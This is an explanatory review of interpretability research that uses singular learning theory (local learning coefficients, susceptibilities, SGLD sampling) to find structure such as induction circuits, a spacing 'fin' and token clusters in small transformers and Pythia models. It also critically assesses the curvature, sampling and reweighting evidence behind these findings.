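The team concludes that the model develops some way of telling spacing tokens apart and counting them, possibly using many heads. They don't have a step-by-step explanation of how this works like the one for induction. The maps also don't establish that the model counts. It might instead assign a higher probability to a run of spaces continuing as the run gets longer, which would make the susceptibilities change gradually without any head counting. Testing whether the model can predict where runs of different lengths end would help distinguish these explanations.

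Head 0:0 could have supplied information about the number of preceding spaces, since it was attending to all of them at about the time the cluster separated. But it later became an ordinary multigram head, so it is unlikely to explain the fin in the final model.

The discovery of the fin is better evidence that susceptibilities are useful than the recovery of the induction circuit, because the fin was new. A search for small groups of specialised heads might well have missed it, since no small group appears to produce it. But until someone finds the mechanism, the fin remains only a pattern in the measurements. Wang and Murfet later tried to limit the fin's growth by changing the training data.

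The fin may also depend heavily on the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. Its small vocabulary often leaves the space before a word as a separate token, which makes spacing tokens unusually common. In some collections, including code, they are the most frequent category. A model whose tokeniser attaches spaces to words might not develop anything like the fin.

#### Agreement between training runs

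The maps from all four training runs look very similar, with the main categories in corresponding regions, similar bands across their width, and a spacing fin in each. Renumbering the heads would leave the distances between tokens unchanged, so the maps can match even though different heads serve the same functions in different models. The average susceptibilities to each category also follow similar curves.

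The runs differ in how the fin forms. The cluster of spacing tokens separates from the body in the first and second runs but not in the third and fourth, so the fin can form without this separation. The team did not examine the additional runs as closely as the first and does not know what causes the difference. They describe the similarity between runs as a sign of a universal organisation, but the four models share an architecture, tokeniser and training distribution, and much of the similarity could come from the text itself.

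#### Shapes that UMAP might create

No map in two or three dimensions can preserve all the distances between points in sixteen dimensions. UMAP gives priority to close neighbours, so the distance between two far-apart groups on a map may mean little. It also tends to spread points evenly, although the original data may be much denser in some places. If it uses too few neighbours for each point, it can produce clusters that do not exist in the data.

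The team used 45 neighbours for the published UMAP maps and tried values from 15 up to the equivalent of about 8,000. They dismissed any feature that did not appear in every version. The spacing cluster at step 9,000 stayed separate when they raised the number of neighbours to 125. Changing how tightly UMAP may pack the points made no substantial difference.

These checks make a false cluster less likely, but the evidence for the fin is still weaker than the evidence for the widening. The fin is not visible in a plot of the first three principal components, where its tokens form a dense clump inside the main body. The information that separates them must therefore lie in PC4 and beyond, where no component accounts for more than 0.33% of the variance. UMAP can reveal such small differences because it depends on which tokens are neighbours, but for the same reason it also exaggerates them.

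The best support for the fin comes from a measurement that does not use UMAP. The team averaged each head's susceptibilities over spacing tokens that follow a run of at least n other spacing tokens, and increased n from 1 to 80. The averages changed with the length of the run, so the order of tokens along the fin reflects a difference already present in the heads' responses.

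## Do the same measurements find structure in larger language models?

The results on the induction circuit and the spacing fin come from a two-layer model with no MLP blocks. Larger models respond to many more patterns, and Baker and colleagues do not expect PCA on its own to find interesting structure in them. In a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning paper, Gordon and colleagues instead searched for clusters of tokens with similar susceptibilities. They studied Pythia-14M, which has MLP blocks, an ordinary vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, and 14 million parameters, about four times as many as the two-layer model.

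The team sampled 60,000 tokens in context from each of thirteen subsets of the Pile, 780,000 in total. They estimated each token's susceptibility for 32 model components, mostly attention heads, so each token is a point in a 32-dimensional space. These components' responses are less similar than those of the test model's heads. PC1 accounts for 71% of the variance, compared with more than 95% in each layer of the test model, although the sampler settings also differ.

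### Why similar tokens should cluster

Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters using "modes" of the data distribution. The distribution can be represented as a table with a row for every context and a column for every possible next token, where each cell holds the probability of that token in that context. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits this table into a sum of much simpler tables, which are the modes. Each mode pairs one pattern across contexts with one pattern across next tokens.

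They give an example with three equally common contexts, all ending in a full stop. A capitalised word always follows the first context, a line break always follows the second, and either can follow the third. If the two continuations are equally likely after the third context, there are two modes. Each cell below gives the value for a capitalised word, then the value for a line break:

| Context | Shared mode | Contrast mode | Sum (actual probabilities) |
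|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalised word follows | ½, ½ | +½, −½ | 1, 0 |
| Line break follows | ½, ½ | −½, +½ | 0, 1 |
| Either can follow | ½, ½ | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |

The shared mode captures what usually follows the end of a sentence, and the contrast mode captures the choice between the two continuations. The ambiguous context does not contribute to the contrast mode.

A token's susceptibilities are a weighted sum of the model's responses to the modes, minus a constant:

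χ(x, y) = Σ s(x, y) · χ_mode − constant

The weights s measure how much each mode explains why y follows x, and they depend only on the text. The responses χ_mode are the same for every token. (The full sum also includes terms that combine one mode's context pattern with another's continuation pattern.) Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar weights, so they should have similar susceptibilities. If the model has not learned a distinction, its response to the corresponding mode should be weak, and tokens that differ only in that distinction should also have similar susceptibilities.

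This argument makes clusters plausible but does not guarantee them. The equation is a change of coordinates, so it holds for any model, including an untrained one. Distinct clusters should appear only if a few modes dominate each token and the model responds strongly to them. Nobody can check this directly on ordinary text, because computing the modes would require the true probability of every continuation. Gordon and colleagues therefore infer modes from the clusters they find rather than testing modes predicted in advance.

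### Finding clusters by conductance

The search links tokens with similar susceptibilities and looks for groups with few links to the outside. The conductance of a group is the share of its members' links, by weight, that lead outside the group. If the members' links have a total weight of 1,000, and links weighing 100 lead outside, the conductance is 0.1. A random group has a conductance close to 1, because nearly all its links lead outside.

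The procedure has six steps:

1. Standardise the values and remove the response that all the components share.
2. Link each token to its 45 nearest neighbours, with stronger links for closer tokens. Distances count relative to the local spacing, so tokens in sparse regions still have strong links.
3. Pick a random token as a seed and follow a random walk along the links, returning to the seed with a probability of 0.001 at each step. Rank the tokens by how often the walk visits them. An approximate version of this calculation reaches about 10,000 tokens.
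4. Take the highest-ranked token, then the top two, the top three and so on, and choose the group with the lowest conductance.
5. If this group contains more than 99% of the tokens reached, treat them all as part of the dense main body and set them aside. If it contains fewer than 20, set aside only the seed. Otherwise, keep the group as a cluster.
6. Repeat from a new seed until fewer than 0.1% of the tokens remain.

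The early attempts mostly land in the main body of tokens and remove it, leaving the smaller groups around its edges. In Pythia-14M, the procedure found 510 clusters averaging 976 tokens each, which together contain about 64% of the sampled tokens.

### What the clusters contain

Many clusters separate different uses of the same token. An asterisk is in one set of clusters when it means multiplication and in another when it marks emphasis in formatted text. An opening parenthesis after a function name is in a different cluster from one that introduces a multiple-choice option. Other clusters group different tokens. For example, one contains the variable names h, u, y, o and w after a multiplication sign, and another contains words such as "However", "Thus" and "Furthermore" at the start of a sentence.

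Some clusters also form sequences. In HTML, the code behind web pages, separate clusters cover the opening angle bracket, the tag name, the attributes, and the parts of the closing tag.

Gordon and colleagues take the separation of different uses as a sign that the model handles them by different mechanisms, but they did not intervene on the model to test this. Multiplication signs and emphasis markers appear in very different contexts, so their losses might change differently under a disturbance even if the same heads help predict both.

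#### How interpretable are they?

The language model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the labels, and the team reviewed them by hand. The paper's main text describes a further check on 30 random clusters, but the appendix shows 30 random examples from each of only 12 clusters. The team chose some of these 12 at random and others to illustrate particular kinds of pattern. In seven of the 12, including all the randomly chosen ones, more than 90% of the examples fitted the label. In one cluster, of capital letters within names and abbreviations, fewer than 75% did. This is good evidence that many clusters have a clear theme, but the sample is too small to estimate how many of the 510 do.

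Most of the themes are also simple. The team sorts the clusters into grammar, mathematics, code, formatting, fixed phrases and other, and describes even the most abstract clusters as quite low-level.

#### A comparison with random noise

To check that the clusters depend on the shape of the loss, the team repeated the analysis with the multiplier nβ set to zero, so that the sampled weights were just the checkpoint's weights plus random noise. This version produced 288 clusters, which were smaller on average than those from the normal analysis and contained a narrower range of tokens. Unlike the normal analysis, it failed to separate opening from closing quotation marks.

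The local posterior therefore contributes something that random noise does not. But noise alone produced more than half as many clusters as the posterior did, so much of the structure may come from how token losses react to almost any change to the weights.

### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are more widely used for finding structure in language models. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite each of a model's internal vectors as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and many respond to recognisable patterns in text.

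The team had no SAEs for Pythia-14M, so they used existing ones for Pythia-70M, with 32,768 features in each of three layers. They took up to 30 examples from each cluster, each with up to 60 tokens of surrounding text. A feature counted as active on the example's target token if its value there was at least 0.1 and among the top 10% of its values in that text. A feature matched a cluster if it was active in at least 80% of the examples. By this rule, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a match.

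As a baseline, the team measured how often each matched feature was active on examples from 20 other clusters. The rate was almost always below 5%. For instance, one feature was active on 90% of the examples in a cluster of "True" and "False" answers to mathematics problems, but on 0.2% of the examples from other clusters.

This baseline shows that the matched features are specific, but it does not estimate how much of the 50.8% could arise by chance. Many clusters consist mostly of a single token, and any feature that responds to that token would match them. A more useful control would group occurrences of one token at random, without using susceptibilities, and measure how often such groups match one of the nearly 100,000 features. If they matched about as often as the clusters, the agreement would be little evidence of anything specific to susceptibilities.

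A cluster without a matching SAE feature is not necessarily spurious either. Several SAE features can be active on the same token, but the clustering puts each token in at most one cluster, so the two methods may pick out different patterns that the token fits.

### Do the clusters persist in models up to 1.4 billion parameters?

Gordon and colleagues also computed susceptibilities for the same tokens in five larger Pythia models. They rebuilt the network of links from each model's susceptibilities and measured the conductance of the 510 clusters from Pythia-14M. In every model, the conductance was well below the value for random groups, which is about 1. Tokens that were close together in the smallest model therefore tended to be close in the larger ones too.

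This is evidence that the larger models also respond consistently to these simple patterns. However, random groups are an easy comparison because their tokens usually have nothing in common. A cluster often consists of the same token in one type of context, and this alone might make the susceptibilities similar. The Pythia models were also all trained on the same text in the same order, so the result may not hold for models with different training data.

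The test could not have discovered structure that only larger models have, because it started from clusters in the smallest one. If Pythia-1.4B had learned a new kind of reasoning, no cluster from Pythia-14M would represent it. To find such structure, researchers need to search the larger models directly. The team did this too, with the following results:

| Parameters in the Pythia model | Clusters | Components measured |
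|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 510 | 32 |
| 31 million | 358 | 56 |
| 70 million | 254 | 56 |
| 160 million | 311 | 158 |
| 410 million | 241 | 410 |
| 1.4 billion | 249 | 410 |

Nearly all the clusters in the larger models had a clear interpretation, but most of the patterns had already appeared in Pythia-14M. Larger models presumably learn more patterns, so the number of clusters is not a good measure of how much a model has learned.

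Gordon and colleagues suggest three reasons for the decline. Larger models are harder to sample, distances become noisier with more components, and a model that responds to more modes may have clusters that are less distinct. The number of components can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-31M and Pythia-70M both have 56, but Pythia-70M yielded about 100 fewer clusters. The team thinks other techniques, such as learning a dictionary of directions from the susceptibilities, may be necessary. Baker and colleagues likewise call it an open question whether more complex analysis will reveal complex structure in larger models.

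### Induction heads in larger models

The most convincing result in the small test model was that PC2 picked out the induction circuit in all four training runs. No published study appears to use LLCs or susceptibilities of individual heads to identify induction heads in Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Baker and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues' estimates of similar quantities in Pythia-70M, but only as evidence that the sampling works at that size. Gordon and colleagues grouped tokens, not heads, and none of their cluster categories corresponds to induction.

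Researchers could do such a study because other methods can already identify the heads. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) includes six Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) ran several models on repeated random text and scored every head by how strongly it attends to the position where an induction head would look. One head in layer 8 stood out in Pythia-160M, but in Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B many heads had high scores and no layer dominated. PCA might have more trouble separating such a large, scattered group than it did with the two or three induction heads of a small model.

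The closest work is *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. It compares geometric measurements with interventions in Pythia-1B, but for a circuit that closes nested brackets.

### The LLC of a whole model

Estimating the LLC of a whole model takes only one set of samples, so researchers can do it for larger models than they can study head by head. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues did this for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025). Theory gives no correct value for these models, so the team checked the estimates against how far each model could be compressed.

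Their main method was quantization, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values. A model with a low LLC has more nearby settings with almost the same loss, so it should tolerate coarser rounding. Roughly, rounding d weights to a grid with spacing h places the model somewhere in a cell of volume h^d. The volume of settings that raise the loss by less than ε is about ε^λ. If the cell may be no larger than this, the number of bits needed for each weight is about

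(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

This is only a rough argument, because a cell can have a small enough volume and still extend beyond the low-loss region.

For each checkpoint, Urdshals and colleagues found the smallest number of values to which they could round the weights without raising the loss by more than 0.5. That is a fairly large increase, which multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by about 0.61, but other thresholds gave similar curves. Over much of training, the number of values needed increased linearly with the estimated LLC, and the linear fits accounted for at least 98% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.98).

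This agreement is encouraging, but the test was weaker than it appears from the figure. The fits leave out some checkpoints, and in most of the models both the LLC and the number of values needed rise during training. Any two quantities that rise steadily will be strongly correlated, even if they are largely unrelated. Comparing different training runs at the same step and with similar loss would be a better test.

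Other ways of compressing or disturbing the models gave less consistent results. When the team replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, compressibility mostly followed the LLC, but the relationship levelled off late in the training of Pythia-6.9B. Adding noise proportional to each weight gave the expected results, but adding noise of a fixed size gave less clear ones. When the team removed whole attention heads, the loss curves were too irregular to compare with the LLC.

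The estimates are also implausibly small. They are in the hundreds even for models with billions of weights, which Urdshals and colleagues list as a serious problem with current practice. Taken literally, the formula above would give far less than one bit per weight. The results therefore support using the estimates to compare checkpoints of the same model, but not to measure complexity in absolute terms.

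### What the measurements cost

One estimate of the LLC for Pythia-6.9B took about 3.5 hours on a single H200, a high-end GPU. Susceptibilities cost much more. Baker and colleagues estimate the time for one checkpoint as

m · C · (T + k · F)

Here m is the number of components, C is the number of samples per component (around 100), and k is the number of probe datasets. T is the time for one training step, and F is the time for a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions without updating its weights. Suppose a model has 384 heads, there are 13 probe datasets, and a training step takes as long as three forward passes. The total is 384 × 100 × (3 + 13), or about 614,000 forward passes. Most of this time is spent computing losses on the probe datasets, and the rest is spent sampling.

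Measuring one checkpoint cost about $2,000 for Pythia-410M and about $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B. The two models have the same number of heads, so the difference comes from the time each sample takes. Increasing the number of heads as well as the number of parameters would raise the cost further.

Baker and colleagues see no practical obstacle to studying models with 10 billion parameters. They say that measuring a model throughout training, at checkpoints spaced further apart as training goes on, typically costs about as much as the training itself, though measuring the small test model took far longer than training it. Preliminary work suggests that measuring only some of the heads could save money. These figures exclude the cost of retraining a model to test whether reweighting its data has the predicted effect.

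## Do the measurements track mechanisms or only the curvature of the loss?

The refined LLC and the susceptibility are both computed from averages over the weight settings that SGLD visits. There are two reasons to doubt that these averages track mechanisms. First, SGLD may not sample from the local posterior that the theory describes, in which case it is unclear what the averages estimate. Second, even accurate estimates may contain no information beyond the curvature of the loss, which researchers can compute from second derivatives without singular learning theory. In the earlier example with one weight, curvature alone gave different tokens different susceptibilities.

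### How accurate is the sampling?

Wang and colleagues trust only the ranking of their estimates, because checkpoints are rarely at a minimum and the true values are unknown. No theorem guarantees that the ranking is correct. In *From Global to Local*, Rohan Hitchcock and Jesse Hoogland explain that existing proofs of SGLD's convergence require the gradient of the loss not to grow too quickly as the weights move away from the solution. Deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in a row, violate this condition if they have two or more layers. Theory gives the exact LLC of these networks, so Hitchcock and Hoogland used them, with up to about 100 million parameters, to test five samplers.

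Plain SGLD was accurate on average only at certain step sizes, where many of its runs failed numerically. RMSProp-SGLD, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight, was accurate over a much wider range. It also ranked pairs of networks more reliably.

The errors also depended on the solution. Plain SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but underestimated the LLC at the most redundant ones. Those solutions have the lowest true LLCs, so this error would exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of solution, not reverse it. This is some reason to trust the order of the estimates, although they were also noisier at the redundant solutions.

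Hitchcock and Hoogland then estimated refined LLCs for attention heads in a four-layer transformer. They had no true values to compare against, so they could only check whether the estimates were stable. RMSProp-SGLD produced consistent curves over training, but plain SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, RMSProp-SGLD failed visibly, while plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number.

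Wang and colleagues used plain SGLD for the two-layer test model, so this problem could affect their curves. It is unlikely to explain their main result, because there is no reason for sampling errors to single out the induction heads in all four training runs. The later studies of Pythia models used adaptive samplers.

A wider set of models with known learning coefficients would help. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, by Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), gives an algorithm that computes the exact coefficient when a model has two parameters and the loss is equivalent to a polynomial. They suggest using the results to calibrate samplers, since it is hard to tell whether SGLD has converged when the true value is unknown. But these models are far smaller than a single head, which has 33,000 weights.

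### Curvature in the two-layer model

The trace of the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, is the sum of the loss's curvatures. Averaging vᵀHv over random vectors v estimates the trace without computing the whole matrix. Wang and colleagues did this for the test model throughout training, using 50 random vectors per estimate.

For the whole model, the trace showed the boundaries between LM1 and LM2 and between LM3 and LM4, but not the one between LM2 and LM3. It also kept rising after LM4, when the LLC had almost levelled off.

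For single heads, the trace partly reproduced the groups that Wang and colleagues had found with the refined LLC. In the first layer, the current-token head was distinct from the rest, and the multigram heads peaked at about the same time. In the second layer, induction head 1:7 peaked later than the other heads, but induction head 1:6 could easily be mistaken for a multigram head. The curves were also unstable, so it was often hard to tell where a head peaked. On computer code, where the refined LLC separated the two induction heads, the trace curves were too noisy to interpret. The team says this may be a problem with its method, since some earlier runs that used less compute were less noisy.

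The agreement between the LLC and the sum of curvatures is informative because the two are unlikely to share the same errors. The sum uses second derivatives at a single parameter setting, while the LLC uses the loss at many nearby settings. Their disagreements are weaker evidence that the LLC contains extra information, because a different summary of the same curvature might have matched the LLC better. A sum of curvatures depends mostly on the steepest directions, whereas the LLC is closer to a count of the directions that the loss constrains.

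At a minimum of the loss, the LLC can't be lower than half the rank of the Hessian (half the number of directions with any curvature), so this would be a natural measure of curvature to compare it with. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate the rank but considered the results inconclusive. They had to choose a threshold below which a curvature counts as zero, and the values had no obvious gap where they could put it. In one version they set the threshold at 500. With their sampler settings, an LLC estimate gives substantial weight to any direction with a curvature above about 7, so this was not a like-for-like comparison.

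They also computed the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which replaces the loss on real text with the loss on text the model generates. It looked much like the Hessian trace but was noisier, and they did not pursue it.

### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

The most thorough test so far is *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, published in November 2026 by Ethan Ji, Wei Wang and Yizhou Sun of the University of California, Los Angeles. They studied all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers with eight attention heads and one MLP each, or 144 components to measure.

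The task was to close nested brackets of four types. After "( [ ]", for example, the next closing bracket has to be ")". When a closing bracket comes next, Pythia-1B predicts the correct one only 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually legal there too. When limited to the four closing brackets, it is right 86% of the time.

Ji and colleagues first identified a circuit without using any geometry. They ablated each component, then restored components one at a time until the model had recovered 80% of its preference for the correct bracket. Probes, attention patterns and path patching helped them assign roles to 26 components in five stages:

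1. The first layer's MLP and all eight of its heads encode the current token.
2. Five MLPs and three heads in the next few layers keep track of which brackets are open.
3. Five later heads read off the type of bracket that has to close next.
4. The MLP in layer 11 (counting from zero) converts this type into a closing bracket.
5. The last three MLPs shape the final prediction.

To check the second stage, they removed a 24-dimensional subspace that encodes the open brackets from the outputs of the components that write to it. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at around 60%. This is good evidence that the model uses the information, and it provides an independent check on the geometric measures.

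The team made two other choices to address problems in earlier work. They replaced the ordinary loss with the KL divergence from the checkpoint's predictions to those of the perturbed model. This divergence is zero at the checkpoint and can't be negative, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum. They also defined a safe region in which the model's predictions stay nearly the same. Among other conditions, the KL divergence may not exceed 0.02 and the ordinary loss may not change by more than 0.1.

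### Adding up curvature in two ways

The second derivatives of this KL divergence form the Fisher information matrix. Its eigenvalues, μ₁, μ₂ and so on, are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions in the component's weights. Ji and colleagues define the Fisher trace as half the sum of these eigenvalues.

If the divergence is exactly quadratic, the LLC estimate also depends only on these curvatures. With s = nβ/γ, the ratio of the weight on the loss to the strength of the pull towards the checkpoint, the estimate is

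λ̂ = ½ · Σ s·μᵢ / (1 + s·μᵢ)

This is called a soft rank. A direction adds almost 1/2 if its curvature is far above 1/s and almost nothing if it is far below. When s is large, the estimate is therefore half the number of constrained directions. When s is very small, it is s times the Fisher trace.

If a component has three directions with curvatures 100, 1 and 0.01, and s is 1, the count is 0.75 and the Fisher trace is 50.5. Doubling the curvature of the steepest direction raises the trace to 100.5 but the count only to 0.752, because that direction was already counted almost in full.

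Real losses aren't exactly quadratic. For random displacements of average size r, the mean divergence is about

r² · A + r⁴ · B

where A is the Fisher trace and B is the quartic coefficient. (Odd powers cancel because displacements in opposite directions are equally likely.) B is positive if the divergence rises faster than a parabola and negative if it levels off. Any information that the estimate has beyond curvature should appear first in B.

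Inside the safe region, the measured divergence was almost exactly quadratic. When the displacements averaged 2.5% of the typical size of a weight, it typically differed from its quadratic approximation by only 0.04%. The correction to the count was typically 0.03% at the largest s for which the team measured it. As for the second doubt, the estimate at this scale reflects curvature and hardly anything else. Directions in which the loss rises only as the fourth power of the displacement are a main reason for preferring the LLC to a simple rank, but they made no visible difference here.

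The count also grew about fourfold with each tenfold increase in s, because there were always more directions with slightly lower curvature. In the exact theory, the estimate converges to the LLC as s grows. For these components it showed no sign of converging, so a count is meaningful only at a stated s.

### Does curvature follow the circuit?

An estimate that reflects only curvature could still track mechanisms, since disturbing a component that contributes more to the model's predictions should change them more. Ji and colleagues compared each measure with the effect of ablating the component, using the same strings for both.

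At the final checkpoint, the LLC estimates and ablation ranked the 144 components similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.64 overall, 0.51 among the heads and 0.80 among the MLPs. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16 overall and was slightly negative among the heads. That test had only 177 closing brackets, and the team had not identified a circuit for natural text.

The correlations also depended on how the noise was scaled. The figures above are for noise proportional to the typical size of the weights in each matrix. With noise of the same absolute size for every weight, which is what plain SGLD adds, the correlations were 0.86 on the artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. The exact LLC does not depend on the choice of coordinates, but estimates from real samples clearly do.

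As a more demanding test, the team checked whether the measures change at the same time as a component's role. For each component, they correlated changes in the measures with changes in its ablation effect between neighbouring checkpoints, after removing what the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step could predict. The table gives the median correlations. The last column uses the typical ablation effect across the whole model instead of the component's own.

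| Measure | Own effect, all 144 components | Own effect, 26 circuit components | Typical effect in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

The Fisher trace had a correlation of 0.51 with the component's own ablation effect, and the correlation was positive for 97% of the components. An independent set of strings, used for 33 of the components, gave a similar result. But the trace followed the typical ablation effect in the model almost as well, so it mostly reflects a trend that the whole model shares and would be a poor guide to which component is changing.

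The count is much more specific to its component, but the correlation was close to zero within the circuit, where the count would be most useful. Among components outside the circuit, it was 0.47. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important by acting more strongly along directions that the task already constrains. As in the example with three directions, this raises the trace but barely affects the count. The near-zero correlation is the paper's strongest evidence against using a component's LLC to detect a growing mechanism.

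The gain Fisher agreed best with ablation. It measures how sharply the predictions change when the component's whole output becomes slightly larger or smaller. This agreement is expected, because such a change is very close to a small ablation, and the gain Fisher doesn't need sampling or singular learning theory. Once the team controlled for it, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining relation to ablation.

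The quartic coefficient did not support the idea that higher-order geometry tracks mechanisms. Its level over training had a weak negative relation to the component's ablation effect (−0.24), and it also followed a trend common to the whole model.

#### Changes that come from elsewhere

A component's curvature can change even if its own weights stay the same, because the divergence depends on the whole model. To measure this effect, the team built hybrid models that combined weights from two checkpoints and divided each change in the Fisher trace among three sources. Later parts of the model accounted for about 44% of the change, earlier parts for 35%, and the component itself for 21%. The traces rose late in training, even though changes in the components' own weights typically lowered them.

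Measuring the eight first-layer heads separately would also have missed most of what they do as a group, because they are redundant. At step 32,000, ablating all eight together reduced the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, but the effects of ablating them one at a time added up to only 0.08. Over training, the sum of their Fisher traces followed the sum of the separate effects but not the joint effect.

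The team also found a small signal beyond ordinary curvature in pairs of components. They compared a measure of how each component changes the model's response to the other with the extra effect of ablating both. For pairs in the circuit, the median correlation was about 0.15 on each of three new sets of strings, compared with 0.05 for other pairs.

### How far do the samples move?

Ji and colleagues got these results by drawing small random displacements directly or by calculating the estimate from the curvatures. They did not use SGLD because it did not stay in the safe region when they tested it on five components and the whole model at four checkpoints. They ran those tests with DevInterp, a software library by William Snell and colleagues (version 2.0, 2026). DevInterp is the field's reference implementation, so the result isn't due to an unusual program.

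With standard settings (γ = 100 and nβ = 636), the weights moved by about three times their typical size at the smaller of two step sizes and seven times at the larger. None of the 48 chains at either step size ended in the safe region.

The distances follow from the size of the noise. At the smaller step size, each step adds noise with a variance of 0.00001 to every weight. After 160 steps the weight has typically moved by the square root of 0.0016, or 0.04, and most weights in Pythia-1B are smaller than that. The pull towards the checkpoint undoes only 0.05% of the displacement per step. Running the chain for longer would move the weights further, because a pull with γ = 100 balances the noise only when the typical displacement reaches 0.1.

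The estimates from these chains were negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases, although a true LLC can't be negative. This happens when the checkpoint is not at a minimum. Suppose the loss is (u − 0.1)²/2 and the checkpoint is at u = 0, with nβ and γ both equal to 100. The true LLC is 1/2. If the checkpoint were at the minimum, the estimate would be 1/4, because γ pulls the samples toward the checkpoint. From u = 0, however, the samples drift to settings with a lower loss than the checkpoint's, and the estimate is −1/8. Pythia-1B was trained on ordinary text, not strings of brackets, so its checkpoints are probably further from a minimum in this test than on their own training data.

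A stronger pull would keep the samples close, but γ would have to be around 700,000 to hold the weights within about 5% of their typical size. The loss then has almost no influence on where the samples go, and they follow the prior, which is the bell curve that the pull creates around the checkpoint. The average rise in loss across these samples still gives the Fisher trace. But they can't give the count, which depends on the loss holding back the samples in steep directions.

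In a larger set of SGLD runs with a much weaker pull toward the checkpoint, the disturbed model could barely predict text. At the final checkpoint, the disturbance raised the loss on closing brackets from 1.4 to 10.6, about the same as guessing uniformly among all 50,304 tokens. If the disturbed model's loss is this high at every checkpoint, the LLC estimate is a constant minus the checkpoint's loss. Over the 154 checkpoints, the estimate for the whole model had a correlation of 0.99 with the negative of the loss, although this explanation worked much less well after step 2,000.

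### What this means for the earlier results

The two-layer model had different sampler settings, so these failures don't carry over directly. For its heads, the pull removes about 10% of the displacement at each step, and the chains reach a stable spread within a few dozen steps.

However, the estimates show that the samples are not very local. With nβ at 30, final refined LLCs between 20 and 50 mean that the average sample raises the model's loss by 0.7 to 1.7, whereas the limit for the safe region in Pythia-1B was 0.1. Perturbing a single head in this way typically raises the loss by more than the whole model's loss fell in LM4 (0.40), when its induction heads formed. The measurement therefore resembles a partial ablation, which may be why the ranking of heads by refined LLC was so close to the ranking by ablation.

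The whole-model LLC curve that defines the five stages fell along with the loss in LM3, so it is not just the loss upside down. In LM4, however, the loss fell by 0.40 while the LLC rose by 8.62. Dividing that rise by the multiplier of about 22 gives an increase of 0.39 in the average damage, the loss added by the disturbance. The loss of the disturbed models therefore hardly changed during LM4. The rise in the LLC shows that the disturbance wiped out what the model had just learned, but it isn't separate evidence of a new structure.

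The best-supported results are those with an outside check. Heads with different functions have different curves, the curves distinguish the induction heads in every training run, and PC2 of the response matrix identifies the induction circuit in all four. These findings don't depend on the LLC estimates being accurate. The most doubtful claims are those that take the estimates literally, for example as the amount of information in a head or as proof that the model became simpler when its LLC fell. Claims that a head itself was changing when its curve rose or fell also need support from another method, because much of the change in Pythia-1B came from other components.

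The answer is less clear for larger models. Urdshals and colleagues used an adaptive sampler for their whole-model estimates, but Ji and colleagues tested only the plain version of the sampler. Urdshals and colleagues list sensitivity to the settings and a likely gap between estimated and true values as their main limitations. The match between their estimates and compressibility does not settle the question, because a measure that mostly followed the falling loss might show the same match.

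Ji and colleagues did not measure susceptibilities. Susceptibilities depend on how the losses vary across the samples, so they could be at least as sensitive to samples that stray too far. No published study appears to have compared susceptibilities with predictions based on curvature alone.

### Few independent checks

Ji and colleagues' study covers only one model and one artificial task. It is very recent and seems to have no published reply yet. A reply could test whether an adaptive sampler stays in the safe region, or whether the count does better on a task the model has fully learned.

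It is still valuable because it is one of the few tests from outside the group that developed the methods. The main papers on refined LLCs and susceptibilities share several researchers, many of them at Timaeus or the University of Melbourne. Hoogland worked on both the refined LLC and the comparison of samplers. Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute produced the compression study, which the institute also funded. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues are independent, but they did not study language models.

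Nobody outside the original group appears to have repeated the grouping of heads by their refined LLCs or the recovery of the induction circuit from susceptibilities. The two-layer model is small enough that the compute required is not the main obstacle.

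## Can reweighting the training text speed up or prevent an induction circuit?

One way to test susceptibilities is to use them to choose a change in the training text, retrain the model, and check whether its structure changes as predicted. Wang and Murfet did this with the two-layer model in January 2026. When they removed certain tokens from the loss, induction heads barely formed, and when they gave the same tokens extra weight, the heads formed earlier. These effects are clear, but producing them may not require susceptibilities, because simple rules for finding repeated text have similar effects.

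### Working backwards from a change in the model

For a small change in the data, the response matrix predicts the change in the observables:

change in observables = response matrix × change in data

(This leaves out the constant nβ.) Patterning sets the left-hand side and solves for the change in the data. With 16 heads and hundreds of thousands of tokens, there are far more unknowns than equations, so many reweightings give the same predicted result. Wang and Murfet take the smallest one, measured by the sum of its squared changes:

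change in data = pseudo-inverse of the response matrix × target change

Every matrix has a pseudo-inverse, even if it has no ordinary inverse. Singular value decomposition shows what the pseudo-inverse does by splitting the response matrix into modes. Each mode has a strength and links a pattern across tokens to a pattern across heads. Shifting the data by one unit along the token pattern moves the observables along the head pattern by a distance equal to the strength. To move the observables by one unit, the pseudo-inverse therefore gives a data shift of one divided by the strength.

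Suppose two modes have strengths 4 and 0.5, and the target is to move one unit along each. The required data changes are 1/4 = 0.25 and 1/0.5 = 2, so the weakly coupled mode needs a data change eight times as large. If a mode has a strength of zero, no small reweighting can move it, and the pseudo-inverse leaves it out.

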